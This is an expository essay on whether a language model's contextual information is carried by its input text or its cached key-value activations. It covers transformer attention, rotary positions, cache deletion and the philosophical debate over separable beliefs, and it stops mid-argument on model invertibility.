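# Text or cached activations: what carries contextual information in a language model

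## How a transformer holds the text it has read

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its general knowledge, such as grammar or the capital of France, is stored in its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. The material for a particular job (a contract, a question, the conversation so far) reaches the model through its context, the whole sequence of text it has received or written in the current session. A model can answer questions about a contract that was not in its training data because the contract is in its context.

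A transformer converts the text it reads into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and keeps them in memory. When it writes its answer, it uses those vectors rather than the words themselves. We can therefore remove a sentence from the model's context either by deleting it from the text and running the model again, or by deleting its vectors from memory. The two operations give different results because of how the model builds the vectors.

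Three sentences will serve as an example throughout:

> The parcel is in the blue locker. The blue locker opens with code 4471. The office closes at six.

A user then asks which code opens the locker with the parcel. The answer is 4471, and working it out requires the first two sentences, one for the parcel's location and one for the code. The third sentence is irrelevant.

### From text to vectors

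Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer cannot take in letters directly, so software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026, *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods*). An embedding step then replaces each token with a vector whose values the model learned in training. Vaswani and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German, and vectors of 512 numbers.

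If every word and full stop in the example is one token, the first sentence occupies positions 1 to 8, the second 9 to 16 and the third 17 to 22. A real tokenizer might well split 4471 into pieces. "Locker" appears at positions 7 and 11, and the embedding step gives it the same vector both times, a vector that has nothing to do with parcels yet.

The vectors now pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs one of the same length, in two steps. The attention step combines vectors from different positions. The feed-forward step applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately. A residual connection adds each step's input to its output, so a token's vector accumulates information as it moves up the stack. Because the feed-forward step works on one position at a time, only attention can carry information from the first sentence to the second.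 Researchers call the numbers a network computes for a particular input its activations, to distinguish them from its weights.

### Queries, keys and values

In the attention step the layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Serret and colleagues compare the arrangement to a database, with the value as the stored record, the key as the label on it and the query as the search term. The comparison breaks down in one respect. A database returns the record that matches, whereas attention returns a blend of all the records, weighted by how well each label fits. Vaswani and colleagues wrote it as

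$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where each row of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ is the query, key or value of one token. The product $QK^{\top}$ holds a score for every pairing of a query with a key. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the square root of the key's length, keeps long vectors from producing scores so large that training stalls. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. For a single token $i$ the result is a weighted average, $\sum_j w_{ij}v_j$, over the values of the tokens it attends to. A layer does this several times in parallel with different matrices, in what engineers call attention heads (the 2017 model had eight), and then combines the results.

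A model that learns by predicting the next token must not have access to that token while it predicts. Causal masking prevents this by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those tokens zero weight. The token at position 11 can therefore draw only on positions 1 to 11.

When the model processes the second "locker", it can draw on "parcel" at position 2 and on the first "locker" at position 7. A few layers up, the vector at position 11 may hold something like "the blue locker, the one with the parcel in it", even though its sentence never mentions a parcel. The architecture allows this, but whether a given model does it with a given text has to be tested by experiment.

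### Word order and rotary positions

The attention formula does not include token positions. Li's survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) shows that scrambling the input of an unmasked attention layer scrambles its output in the same way and changes nothing else. Vaswani and colleagues supplied the positions by adding a pattern of sines and cosines to each embedding. The most common method in open models today is the rotary position embedding from *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021).

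Rotary embedding treats the numbers in a query or key as pairs, and each pair as a point in a plane. It rotates the point around the origin by an angle proportional to the token's position: $m\theta$ for a query at position $m$, $n\theta$ for a key at position $n$. Rotations combine by adding their angles, so the score for the two becomes

$$(R(m\theta)\,q_m)^{\top}(R(n\theta)\,k_n)=q_m^{\top}R((n-m)\theta)\,k_n$$

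and depends only on the distance $n-m$. Different pairs turn at different speeds. The fast ones separate neighbouring words and the slow ones register longer distances.

The two occurrences of "locker" are four positions apart. Adding a thousand tokens before the example does not change that distance, so the rotation between them stays the same. Removing the second sentence, however, moves "office" from position 18 to position 10 and reduces its distance from "parcel" from 16 to 8. Deleting text therefore removes content and also changes the rotation between tokens on either side of the gap.

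Models usually rotate only the queries and keys, because position is meant to influence which tokens get weight, while the values supply the content. Rotation is common but not universal. According to Li, BLOOM and Falcon, two older open models, subtract a penalty that grows with distance, while Kimi K3, a 2026 model, has no explicit position encoding and tracks order through a recursive decay mechanism. OpenAI has never published how GPT-4 handles positions.

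### Prefill, the cache and decoding

A model processes a request in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes the whole context in parallel. According to *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026), prefill serves to compute and store the keys and values of all input tokens and to produce the first token of the answer. The stored keys and values, for every token at every layer, are the cached activations, or KV cache. With rotary positions, the cache normally holds each key already rotated, so the model rotates it only once.

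The second phase is decoding. In the example, the context now consists of the three sentences and the user's question. At each layer, the model compares the last token's query with all the keys up to that point and takes in the weighted values. After the top layer, a final transformation turns that token's vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and the model picks a token, ideally "4471" or its first piece. It then takes the chosen token as input, computes its keys and values, adds them to the cache and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

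The cache saves the model from having to process the entire context again for each new token. This works because causal masking prevents tokens from influencing the ones before them, so later text never changes an earlier entry.

After prefill, the text could be deleted and the model would give the same answer, because it works from the cached vectors of "4471" and the tokens around it. According to OpenAI's developer guide, its prompt caching service, which keeps the cache between requests, stores key and value tensors (arrays of numbers), "not the tokens themselves".

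These arrays are large. *Stream2LLM* (2026) gives the number of values per token as $2Ld\,h_{kv}/h$, where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the length of the token's vector, $h$ the number of attention heads and $h_{kv}$ the number of separate key-value heads, which is often smaller than $h$ because several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives a figure of 500 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the 97-character locker example takes up about 11 megabytes. The arrays add no new facts about lockers, since the model can rebuild them from the characters and its own weights. Designs also differ in what they store. In the latent attention of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the cache holds one compressed vector per token, from which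 the model reconstructs the keys and values for all its heads, plus a small part for position.

### What a deletion leaves behind

*Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the cache stores representations the model computed from the earlier context, not independent encodings of single tokens. Clearing the cache entries for an eight-token sentence therefore doesn't necessarily remove the sentence's information.

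Small numbers make the difference plain. Take a context of three tokens with values $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, and suppose that in the first layer the third token attends to them with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Leave aside the residual connection and the matrices between layers. What token 3 then stores for later use is

$$0.2\,v_1+0.5\,v_2+0.3\,v_3.$$

Removing token 1's entry from the cache stops later tokens from attending to token 1, but the $0.2\,v_1$ inside token 3 remains. A fourth token that puts half of its attention weight on token 3 still receives $0.1\,v_1$.

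Compare this with running the model again on a text that never contained token 1. The softmax now divides the weight between the two remaining tokens in the old proportion of 5 to 3, and token 3 stores

$$0.625\,v_2+0.375\,v_3$$

because $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and $0.3/0.8=0.375$. No trace of $v_1$ remains. The proportion stays exact here because, in the first layer, keys and values come straight from the embeddings, and the distance between tokens 2 and 3 has not changed. One layer further up even the value of token 2 differs, since token 2 had also attended to token 1.

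In the toy case, one could repair the cached version by subtracting $0.2\,v_1$ and dividing by 0.8. This does not work in a real model. The cache stores keys and values but not the attention weights. A more serious problem is that the feed-forward step after attention is nonlinear, so by the next layer the contribution of $v_1$ is no longer a separate term that can be subtracted.

*KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on erasing text from the cache after the model has processed it, divides the context into a prefix, the span to delete, and a suffix containing everything after the span. Causal masking prevents prefix tokens from attending to the span, so their cache entries are the same as they would have been without it. Suffix tokens can attend to the span, so from the second layer up their entries can contain information from it. The span can therefore influence an answer when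 later tokens attend either to its own entries or to suffix entries that contain information from it. Emptying the span's entries prevents only the direct influence.

Cutting "The blue locker opens with code 4471" out of the cache leaves the eight entries of the first sentence exact. The six entries for the office's closing time are no longer exact, because the model computed them with the code available, even though the office has nothing to do with the code. If the first sentence is cut instead, every later entry may be inexact, including the one for the second "locker", which may still hold the link to the parcel. If the third sentence is cut, the only text after it is the user's question, if the model has already read it. The third sentence is harmless to remove both because its subject is unrelated and because it comes last, and one would have to reorder the sentences to find out which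 reason matters.

The cut also leaves a gap in the position numbering. Because rotations add, an engineer can close the gap by rotating the cached keys. For example, turning the key of "office" back by eight positions gives $R(-8\theta)R(18\theta)=R(10\theta)$, the rotation for its new position. Yu and colleagues point out that this corrects the suffix's positions, but its entries were still computed with the deleted text present. The exact remedy is to keep the prefix entries and rerun prefill on everything after the deletion. Commercial services do the same. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tells users of its coding tool that a change anywhere in the prefix makes the system recompute everything after it. Removing only the span's own entries takes less computation but can fail badly, as Li and colleagues found.

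Someone can delete a sentence from either the text or the cached activations, with different effects. Which of the two is the vehicle of the information in the context, the state that carries the content? The text is what the user wrote, and the model can rebuild every cached vector from it. The cached activations are what the model uses when it answers. Propositional modularity, the thesis that beliefs are separate states with their own meanings and effects, implies that a believer can lose one belief and keep the rest. This raises a second question for both the text and the cached activations, which is whether the model loses only one proposition when someone deletes the sentence about the code.

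## What a separate belief would be, and what a clean test of one requires

Propositional modularity comes from a dispute about human memory. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if a certain kind of neural network is the right model of human memory, then beliefs do not exist. Their argument required them to say what makes one belief separate from another, and their answer gives us something to test in a language model.

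### Three conditions on a belief

People explain one another's behaviour by what they believe and want. Ramsey and colleagues treat this habit as a theory, called folk psychology, that posits beliefs much as chemists once posited phlogiston to explain burning. On their reading, folk psychology takes beliefs to be "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in producing other beliefs and behaviour.

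Functional discreteness means that a person can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. For example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues accept that nobody could have this belief without knowing a good deal about cars, keys and refrigerators. They claim only that, given that knowledge, a person can gain or lose the belief while their other beliefs stay the same.

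A state is semantically interpretable if it has a content and that content figures in general laws. For example, someone who thinks that snow in the mountains delays the train, and then learns that there is snow there, will typically conclude that the train will be late. This holds for anyone with those two beliefs, however much they differ in other ways.

The causal condition is the most demanding. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying. According to Ramsey and colleagues, it is common sense that there is a fact about whether he used the belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both. A belief can therefore be relevant to a conclusion without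 helping to cause it on a given occasion.

Most older models of memory easily meet these conditions. In a semantic network like the one Collins and Quillian proposed in 1972, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. Removing a node deletes one proposition. If a search of the network ends without reaching the node for "cats have paws", that proposition played no part in the answer.

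### Sixteen propositions in one set of weights

Ramsey and colleagues built a tiny network, Network A, to show how a memory could fail the conditions. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded 16 short propositions as strings of 16 ones and zeros. Ten were true, such as "dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "fish have legs". They trained the network by back propagation, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the output, and stopped when its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

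The network stores what it has learned in its connection weights and its biases, which are constants added to a unit's input. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, there are 68 weights and five biases. None of them belongs to a single proposition, as the coding shows. "Dogs have fur" switches on eight input units. The same six of these are also on for both "cats have fur", which is true, and "fish have fleas", which is false. Adjusting the weights on those six units to improve one answer will therefore affect the others. When the network receives "dogs have fur", all four hidden units respond, with the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, through connections that also serve the other propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in the computation.

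They then trained Network B on the same 16 propositions plus "fish have eggs". In a semantic network, one could point to the addition, but the differences between Networks A and B were "many and widespread", and no set of them corresponded to the fact about eggs. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because training runs usually start from different random weights. If these two did, some of the differences have nothing to do with eggs, and the comparison cannot separate those from the rest.

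Ramsey and colleagues also make an argument about semantic interpretability. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, as would any number of others trained on slightly different lists. Ramsey and colleagues hold that these networks have nothing in common that a connectionist theory could describe and use in a law. Common sense treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a psychological kind, but on this account they would be just a mixed group.

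The conclusion is conditional on human memory working like Network A. Ramsey and colleagues offer no evidence that it does and say that it is too early to tell. They also observe that a reader who finds it absurd to deny beliefs can use the same argument to reject the networks as models of human memory. Even a false theory can be about real things, since Ptolemy was wrong about the planets and the planets exist. If folk psychology is false, it follows that there are no beliefs only if nothing in the better theory is enough like a belief to count as one. Ramsey and colleagues admit that this is a judgment call.

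### From weights to a context

All of this concerned lasting knowledge stored in weights. A language model may well spread its general knowledge over its weights much as Network A spreads its facts about dogs. The locker sentences are different because the model holds them in activations.

That changes the force of two objections that Ramsey and colleagues discussed. One was that a person can learn a fact by hearing it once, as when we tell Henry where the keys are and he remembers, whereas Network A would need retraining. Ramsey and colleagues declined to answer this in detail because their claim was conditional on such networks being good models of memory, so the networks' failure as models would not refute it. A transformer can pick up a fact from one sentence in its context without retraining. If neural networks gain beliefs one at a time, they most likely do so in context.

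Other critics proposed that the belief that dogs have fur is identical to the pattern of activation (21, 75, 73, 12). In 1990, a good answer was that most of us have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, while an activation pattern lasts only as long as the input, and Network A can have only one at a time. The KV cache removes both grounds for that answer, since it holds the vectors for the parcel alongside those for the closing time throughout the session, whether or not any later token attends to them. The vectors last only for the session, but a belief can also be brief, as Henry's belief about the keys may be.

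The worry about sharing does carry over, because the cached vector for the second "locker" may combine the colour of the locker, the parcel inside it and the grammar of the sentence in the same few thousand numbers. Haybron (2000), in *The Causal and Explanatory Role of Information Stored in Connectionist Networks*, argued that any problem with explaining a network's behaviour by selected items of stored information comes from storing many items on top of one another, not from spreading an item over many units. For example, if the fact about the code were spread over eight token entries in the cache, we could still remove it cleanly by removing all eight, provided that none of them also held something else, such as the parcel's location.

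Ramsey and colleagues also conceded that a network might have hidden discrete coding, like a word processor that scatters a sentence over many memory addresses. Nobody could find the sentence by looking, but a programmer who knew the addresses could erase it alone. They said they could not rule out such coding in a network and that its discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but they put the burden of showing it on the critic. In a language model, the critic can at least try, because every activation can be inspected and changed.

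### Must a belief be a separate part?

Several philosophers replied that the common-sense idea of belief does not require each belief to be a separate internal part. If they are right, a system can have beliefs even if its network fails every test for such parts.

A year before the paper by Ramsey and colleagues appeared, Andy Clark argued in *Beyond Eliminativism* that a good high-level description may group together physically quite different mechanisms, and that "believes that dogs have fur" may be useful in this way without naming any discrete inner state. If so, the lack of anything in common between the weights of networks A and B would be no objection to ascribing the belief to both. In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark argued that "Pepa believes that the sun will shine" does not imply a sentence-like item in Pepa's head, just as a sentence about protein folding does not imply that proteins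 have grammar. He allows that the only vehicle of such a belief may be the whole person in her surroundings. For a language model, that would make the vehicle the entire system of text, weights and cache, and it would be a mistake to search for the part that holds the code.

Clark at one stage accepted that individual beliefs must be causes, and he proposed a way to tell which belief caused an action without looking inside the agent. On his test, a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but would have dialled without the belief that cats have fur, so only the first belief caused the call. The test works even if the two beliefs share every weight in the network.

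Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, replied with a counterexample about Clouseau. Suppose his belief about the train convinced him and he never thought of the hotel. Without the belief about the train, he might well have remembered the hotel and drawn the same conclusion. By Clark's test, the belief about the train was therefore not a cause, although by hypothesis it was. Stich added that such cases are common, since people often have several sufficient grounds for the same conclusion. This seems to me the most useful objection in the exchange for anyone who plans to delete sentences and see whether the answers change, because deleting a sentence is a way of carrying out Clark's test.

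<br>

Clark later gave up the requirement. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of Clark's book *Associative Engines*, Stich (1994) reports that Clark had come to reject the idea that folk psychology must treat beliefs as straightforward causes. Stich replied that nobody can settle what ordinary people think beliefs are by reflection alone, though he and other philosophers had tried, and he called for experiments.

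Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, kept beliefs as inner causes and attacked the logic instead. She reconstructed the argument in four steps:

1. The network has no separate, identifiable part that represents a single proposition.
2. So the representation of a single proposition plays no causal role in the network's computation.
3. Folk psychology holds that single beliefs do play causal roles.
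4. So if the best models of human cognition are networks of this kind, folk psychology is false.

Step 2 follows from step 1 only if a state must be a separate part to be a cause, and Egan finds no argument for that. Her counterexample is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as one thing with one effect, although the chemical structure that realises it may have no distinct role in biochemistry. She thinks common sense requires beliefs to be inner causes with contents, but does not specify how the brain realises them. Children attribute beliefs proficiently by about the age of six, and there is no evidence that they have opinions about cognitive architecture by then.

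The gene example shows that a spread-out state can be a cause, but not how two states that share all their weights could be active on different occasions, as Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train must be. *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (Forster and Saidel, 1994) addresses this point with a small network, presented as a counterexample to the claim that when the units and connections behind one representation are active, every representation they encode is active too. Egan cites the network as one in which a single distributed representation can come or go alone. A defender of the 1990 argument can answer that nothing in such a model is both truly distributed and truly discrete. That answer depends on how much sharing a network needs to count as distributed, a question that will also arise for cached activations.

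Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, put a dilemma to Ramsey and colleagues. If common sense requires only that some mechanism implements beliefs, no discovery about networks can refute it. If it requires a mechanism with separate parts, a discovery could refute it, but nobody has shown that common sense requires this. He points out that we can say David believes the sand is hot whether David is an adult, a small child or a chimpanzee, without assuming that anything similar goes on inside them.

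Stich himself came to doubt the last step of the argument, which infers that there are no beliefs from the premise that common sense is badly wrong about them. Whether this follows depends on how the word "belief" gets its reference. If a word refers only to what fits nearly everything the theory says, the terms of almost any mistaken theory refer to nothing. On a looser account, phlogiston exists and is oxygen. Stich concluded that no correct theory of reference exists to settle such cases, and that "there are no beliefs" is probably neither true nor false.

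Experiments on a language model can settle whether the information from one sentence behaves as a separate state inside that model, but not what common sense requires or what "belief" refers to. The three conditions are precise enough for these experiments even if Egan and Bogdan are right about common sense.

### Three tests on one sentence

Functional discreteness can be tested by removing one sentence from a context and checking what the model loses. Suppose the context gives a parcel's location, then says "The blue locker opens with code 4471", then gives the closing time. An experimenter asks the model for all three facts, removes the locker sentence and asks again. The model should lose the code and keep the other two. Counting right and wrong answers is a coarse measure because it can miss small shifts in the model's probabilities, which almost any edit will cause. The experimenter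 has to decide beforehand how large a shift in the other two answers counts as a loss.

Egan noticed that it is impossible to lose strictly one belief. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. Likewise, a model that loses the code should also lose the fact that the code ends in 1. A fair test therefore allows the model to lose the belief's consequences along with the belief, and checks that it loses nothing else.

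Semantic interpretability here tests whether we can identify the state that carries a given content. This is easy in the text, where we can read the sentence, but in the activations someone has to find a state that means "the blue locker opens with 4471" and recognise it again in a different context. If the state takes an unrelated form each time the preceding sentence changes, we have the same problem as with Networks A and B. A related question about the vehicle is whether it holds its content explicitly, ready for use.

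The causal condition requires testing which sentence produced the answer, which raises the same difficulty as the Clouseau case. If we add a fourth sentence, "A note on the desk gives the code of the blue locker as 4471," the model will probably answer 4471 when either of the two sentences that give the code is missing and fail when both are. This shows that each is sufficient, but not which one the model used when both were present. Changing the number in one sentence to 9902 and seeing which number the model gives may not settle this, because the context then contradicts itself and the model may handle that differently. To find out what happened in the original run, an experimenter has to intervene on the run itself, for instance by blocking attention to one sentence at a time. Even that can go wrong in the way Stich described, if the model falls back on the other sentence when one becomes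 unavailable.

### Clean and fat-handed interventions

Each of these tests measures how a change affects the answer, so the kind of change matters. A falling barometer often comes before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one. Interventionists, philosophers who explain causation through this sort of manipulation, say that X causes Y if some suitable change to X would change Y. A suitable change overrides whatever normally sets X, as the hand overrides the air pressure. It also affects Y only through X and does not coincide with some other cause of Y. A clean intervention on a belief, or on a cached state, alters only that state and affects the answer only through it.

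The requirement to override the normal causes, known as the surgical constraint, is awkward to apply to minds. *Interventionism and mental surgery* (Kaiserman, 2018) discusses John Campbell's claim that this constraint forces interventionists to amend their account before applying it to psychology. People normally form beliefs from evidence and reasoning. An experimenter who set a belief surgically would have to suspend that process, and we might then learn little about how minds usually work. The problem is milder for language models. Deleting a sentence from the text and running the model again leaves its normal processing intact, but altering the cache directly overrides that processing and may put the model in a state that no text would have produced.

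An intervention is fat-handed when it changes several variables at once. Suppose we want to know whether Henry goes to the kitchen because he believes the keys are in the refrigerator, so we tell him that someone has moved them. He gives up the belief, but he also starts to wonder who has been in his refrigerator, and he may go to the kitchen to find out. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argued that psychological interventions are likely to be fat-handed and also soft, meaning that they influence a variable while its other causes still act on it. The 2020 journal version adds that it is hard to estimate how many things a given intervention changed, or what it did at all.

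A little algebra shows the damage. Let $X$ be the state an experimenter wants to change and $Z$ something else that affects the answer $Y$, and assume for simplicity that the effects add up. An intervention that changes both gives

$$\Delta Y = a\,\Delta X + b\,\Delta Z,$$

where $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly each one affects the answer. The experimenter observes $\Delta Y$ and wants $a$. One observation cannot fix two unknowns. She needs either a way to hold $Z$ still or a second intervention that changes $Z$ alone and so reveals $b$. In a transformer the effects need not add up, which makes holding $Z$ still the safer choice.

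Eronen raised another problem, which mostly does not arise for language models. In psychology, he argued, researchers can realistically hold confounding factors fixed only across groups, and a result about a group does not justify conclusions about one person. We cannot observe Henry twice from the same moment, once with the belief and once without it. We can run a language model on the same context a thousand times with the same weights, so comparison within a single "subject" is easy. Measurement is also easier because we can record every activation before and after a change, although we cannot tell from the altered numbers alone which contents changed.

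Deleting the sentence about the code leaves the characters of the other two sentences unchanged, but it is a fat-handed change to the activations. It removes the code, the second mention of the locker and any link to the parcel stored there, and it changes both the position and content of the entries for the closing time. It also shortens the context and removes a sentence that could have distracted the model from other questions. If the answer about the closing time changes, any of these could be responsible. Replacing 4471 with another four-digit number would disturb much less, since length and positions stay the same if the tokenizer splits both numbers alike. This would show that the model reads the code from that place, but not what happens when a belief about the code is absent, because the model would have a different one.

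Blocking attention to the sentence's cached entries keeps the length and positions fixed, but it leaves copies of the information in later entries, as the three-token toy calculation showed. This method has the opposite problem because it changes only part of the target.

### Sentences and propositions do not match one to one

So far, the experimenter has tried to remove the belief that the code is 4471 by removing a sentence. But even removing a sentence completely, with no side effects in the activations, would not always remove exactly one proposition.

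A single sentence can contain several claims. "The parcel, which came on Tuesday, is in the blue locker on the second floor" gives the day of arrival, the locker and the floor, and deleting it removes all three. A single claim can also be spread over several sentences, as in "The code has four digits. It starts with 44. It ends with 71." None of these sentences states the whole code, and removing any one of them can leave the model unable to give it, or able to guess part of it.

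A sentence can depend on an earlier one for its meaning. If the second sentence had read "It opens with code 4471", deleting the parcel sentence would leave "it" with nothing to refer to. The second sentence's meaning would change even though its wording stayed the same. This change comes from how English works, although it looks like a failure of discreteness in the model.

Information can remain in the context after we delete the sentence that stated it, because other sentences may presuppose it, that is, take it for granted without stating it. "The blue locker opens with code 4471" presupposes that there is a blue locker, so the model still has that fact after we delete "The parcel is in the blue locker". The user's question, which code opens the locker with the parcel, presupposes that the parcel is in a locker. Only one locker and one code remain in the context, so the model can answer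 4471 without the deleted sentence or any trace of it in the cache. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the deleted sentence left a trace in the cache. Adding "The red locker opens with code 9902" before the experiment fixes the test, because the model then needs the parcel's location to choose between the two codes.

A deletion can even add a belief. Suppose the context also says "Since Monday the code of the blue locker has been 5830." A model that reads all of it should answer 5830. If the new sentence is deleted, the model should go back to 4471, an answer it would not have given before the deletion. This is correct behavior, because only the deleted sentence said that the earlier code had been replaced.

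These cases show that deleting text from a context doesn't always remove exactly one proposition. Before deleting anything, the experimenter has to list what a careful human reader would infer from the full context and from the shortened one. The prediction to test is the difference between the two lists. The shortened context may lose one proposition, several or none, and it may also imply something new.

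## Text or cached activations: the case for each

An experimenter can work out what a model should lose from a deletion by listing what a reader could infer before and after it. She then has to decide whether to delete from the text or the cache, which depends on which one carries the information. There is a good argument for each, but both include a step that is weaker than it seems.

### The rebuild argument for the text

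1. Given the model's weights, the tokens of a context fix every vector in the cache.
2. So an engineer can throw the cache away, rebuild it from the tokens and get the same answer.
3. If we can destroy one state and recreate it from another without changing the answer, the second state carries the information and the first is a convenience.
4. So the text carries the information in the context.

Premise 1 holds for a model that runs undisturbed, because prefill has no random step. The only random step is picking a token from the model's final probabilities.

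Premise 2 needs a caveat about rounding. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) compared runs with and without a cache in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. The two kinds of run add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the result when numbers are rounded. The generated text diverged for every model, sampling strategy and input in the study, and it diverged early where the model was nearly undecided between tokens. With 32-bit numbers, the discrepancy shrank by at least eight orders of magnitude. Nothing here suggests that the cache holds a fact about the locker that the text lacks, so a defender of the text can attribute the divergence to rounding. An experimenter should still rerun the unchanged context a few times to see how much the answers vary before attributing a change to her deletion.

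Premise 3 is the weak one. Being able to rebuild the cache from the text shows that the text is enough to produce it, but not that the model uses the text when it answers. Similarly, a programmer can delete a compiled program and rebuild it from the source code, but the processor only runs the compiled version. The premise also gets some of its appeal from the idea that the text can't be rebuilt from the cache, which is false for ordinary contexts.

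### Beliefs written in English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, defend the text in a different way. They discuss language agents, which are programs that wrap a language model and keep files of what the agent has observed, wants and plans. Their main example is a set of characters in a simulated town called Smallville. The program records each character's observations as English sentences in a file called the memory stream, selects the relevant ones and gives them to the model, which plans the character's day. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

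1. To believe that P is to have a representation with the content P and the right causal powers. (This is representationalism, which they take to be the most common view among philosophers of mind.)
2. A sentence in the memory stream has a content, and its presence there affects what the agent does, much as common-sense psychology would predict.
3. So an agent believes that P when its memory stream contains a sentence that states P.

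They conclude of these agents that "their language of thought is English". If so, functional discreteness is easy to achieve, because anyone can delete one line from a file. But the deleted information may remain elsewhere in the file. The program also prompts the model to draw general conclusions from its memories, and writes these and the daily plans back into the stream. An agent that noted "The parcel is in the blue locker" may have written "Fetch the parcel from the blue locker after lunch" an hour later, and deleting the first line leaves the second. Information spreads into later cache entries in a similar way, but here we can find the leftover line by reading the file.

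The argument supports a narrower claim than the slogan. The sentences are in memory files outside the context, and the model cannot access one until the program copies it into a prompt. If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right, the belief belongs to the whole agent (the program, the files and the model together), but that leaves open what carries the information once the model has read the prompt. Premise 2 also omits the selection procedure and the prefill pass that come between the line in the file and anything the agent does.

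They also argue that agents have beliefs under theories that do not mention storage. Dispositionalists identify a belief with a pattern of actual and possible behaviour, and interpretationists ascribe whatever beliefs make the behaviour look rational. Someone who holds either view can agree that the agent believes the parcel is in the blue locker without taking a position on what carries that belief.

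### Attention never reads a string

The argument for the activations starts from what the model computes with.

1. The state that carries a content for a system is the one its computations use when it acts on that content.
2. Attention computes with queries, keys and values, and no layer takes characters as input.
3. So the text affects the answer only through the activations.
4. So the activations carry the information in the context.

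People who accept this often go two steps further:

5. Attention mixes information from different positions, and the feed-forward steps transform the mixture.
6. So separate facts exist only at the text interface, where sentences go in and come out, and the model holds no separate beliefs.

Steps 2 and 3 follow from the architecture. The inference to step 4 is open to the objection that the activations themselves act only through electric charges in memory chips, so the same reasoning seems to make the charges the vehicle. One reply is that the charges and the activations are the same state described in two ways, while the text is a separate state that causes the activations. I think this reply works, but the argument then depends entirely on premise 1, which defines a vehicle as whatever the system uses at the moment of acting. Someone who cares about what the user told the model, or about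 what survives when the server clears its memory, has no reason to accept that definition.

Step 6 does not follow from step 5, because a mixed state can still be separable. Suppose a vector of two numbers has to hold two facts. The model records the code along the direction $u=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and the closing time along $v=(-0.8,\,0.6)$. With three units of the first and two of the second, it stores

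$$s=3u+2v=(0.2,\;3.6).$$

Both numbers depend on both facts, so neither represents the code alone. But the dot product of $s$ and $u$ is $0.2\times0.6+3.6\times0.8=3$, the amount of the code fact. Subtracting $3u$ from $s$ leaves $(-1.6,\,1.2)$, which is $2v$, so the closing time is unchanged.

This works because $u$ and $v$ are at right angles. If the closing time instead lies along $w=(0,\,1)$, which overlaps with $u$, the stored vector is $3u+2w=(1.8,\,4.4)$. Its component along $u$ is then 4.6, because part of the closing time's contribution lies along $u$. If an experimenter removes that whole component to delete the other fact, she gets $(-0.96,\,0.72)$ and damages the closing time, because the amount along $w$ drops from 2 to 0.72. She could avoid this if she knew both directions and solved for both amounts, but that becomes harder when the vector holds more facts than it has entries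 or when a feed-forward step has combined the facts nonlinearly.

Given the mixing argument, we cannot expect to find one fact per number, or even one per token. It is still an empirical question whether a trained model keeps its facts in directions that someone can find and change one at a time, and researchers test this with probes and interventions. Ramsey and colleagues left the same question open in 1990 when they conceded that a network might have hidden discrete coding.

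### Hidden states determine the prompt

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's activations keep all the information in the text, although blending many words into one vector might seem to lose detail. A function is injective if different inputs never give the same output. The paper claims that two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state (the vector a layer outputs for a token) at the last token.

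The proof fixes two prompts $s$ and $s'$ and measures the gap between their last-token states $\mathbf{r}$ as a function of the weights $\theta$:

$$h(\theta)=\lVert \mathbf{r}(s;\theta)-\mathbf{r}(s';\theta)\rVert^2.$$

The components of a standard transformer are real-analytic, a strong kind of smoothness, so $h$ is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. For any two prompts, one can construct weights that distinguish them, so $h$ is not zero everywhere. Training starts from random weights, which have no chance of landing on the set where $h$ is zero, and the proof shows that a finite number of gradient descent steps does not move them onto it.

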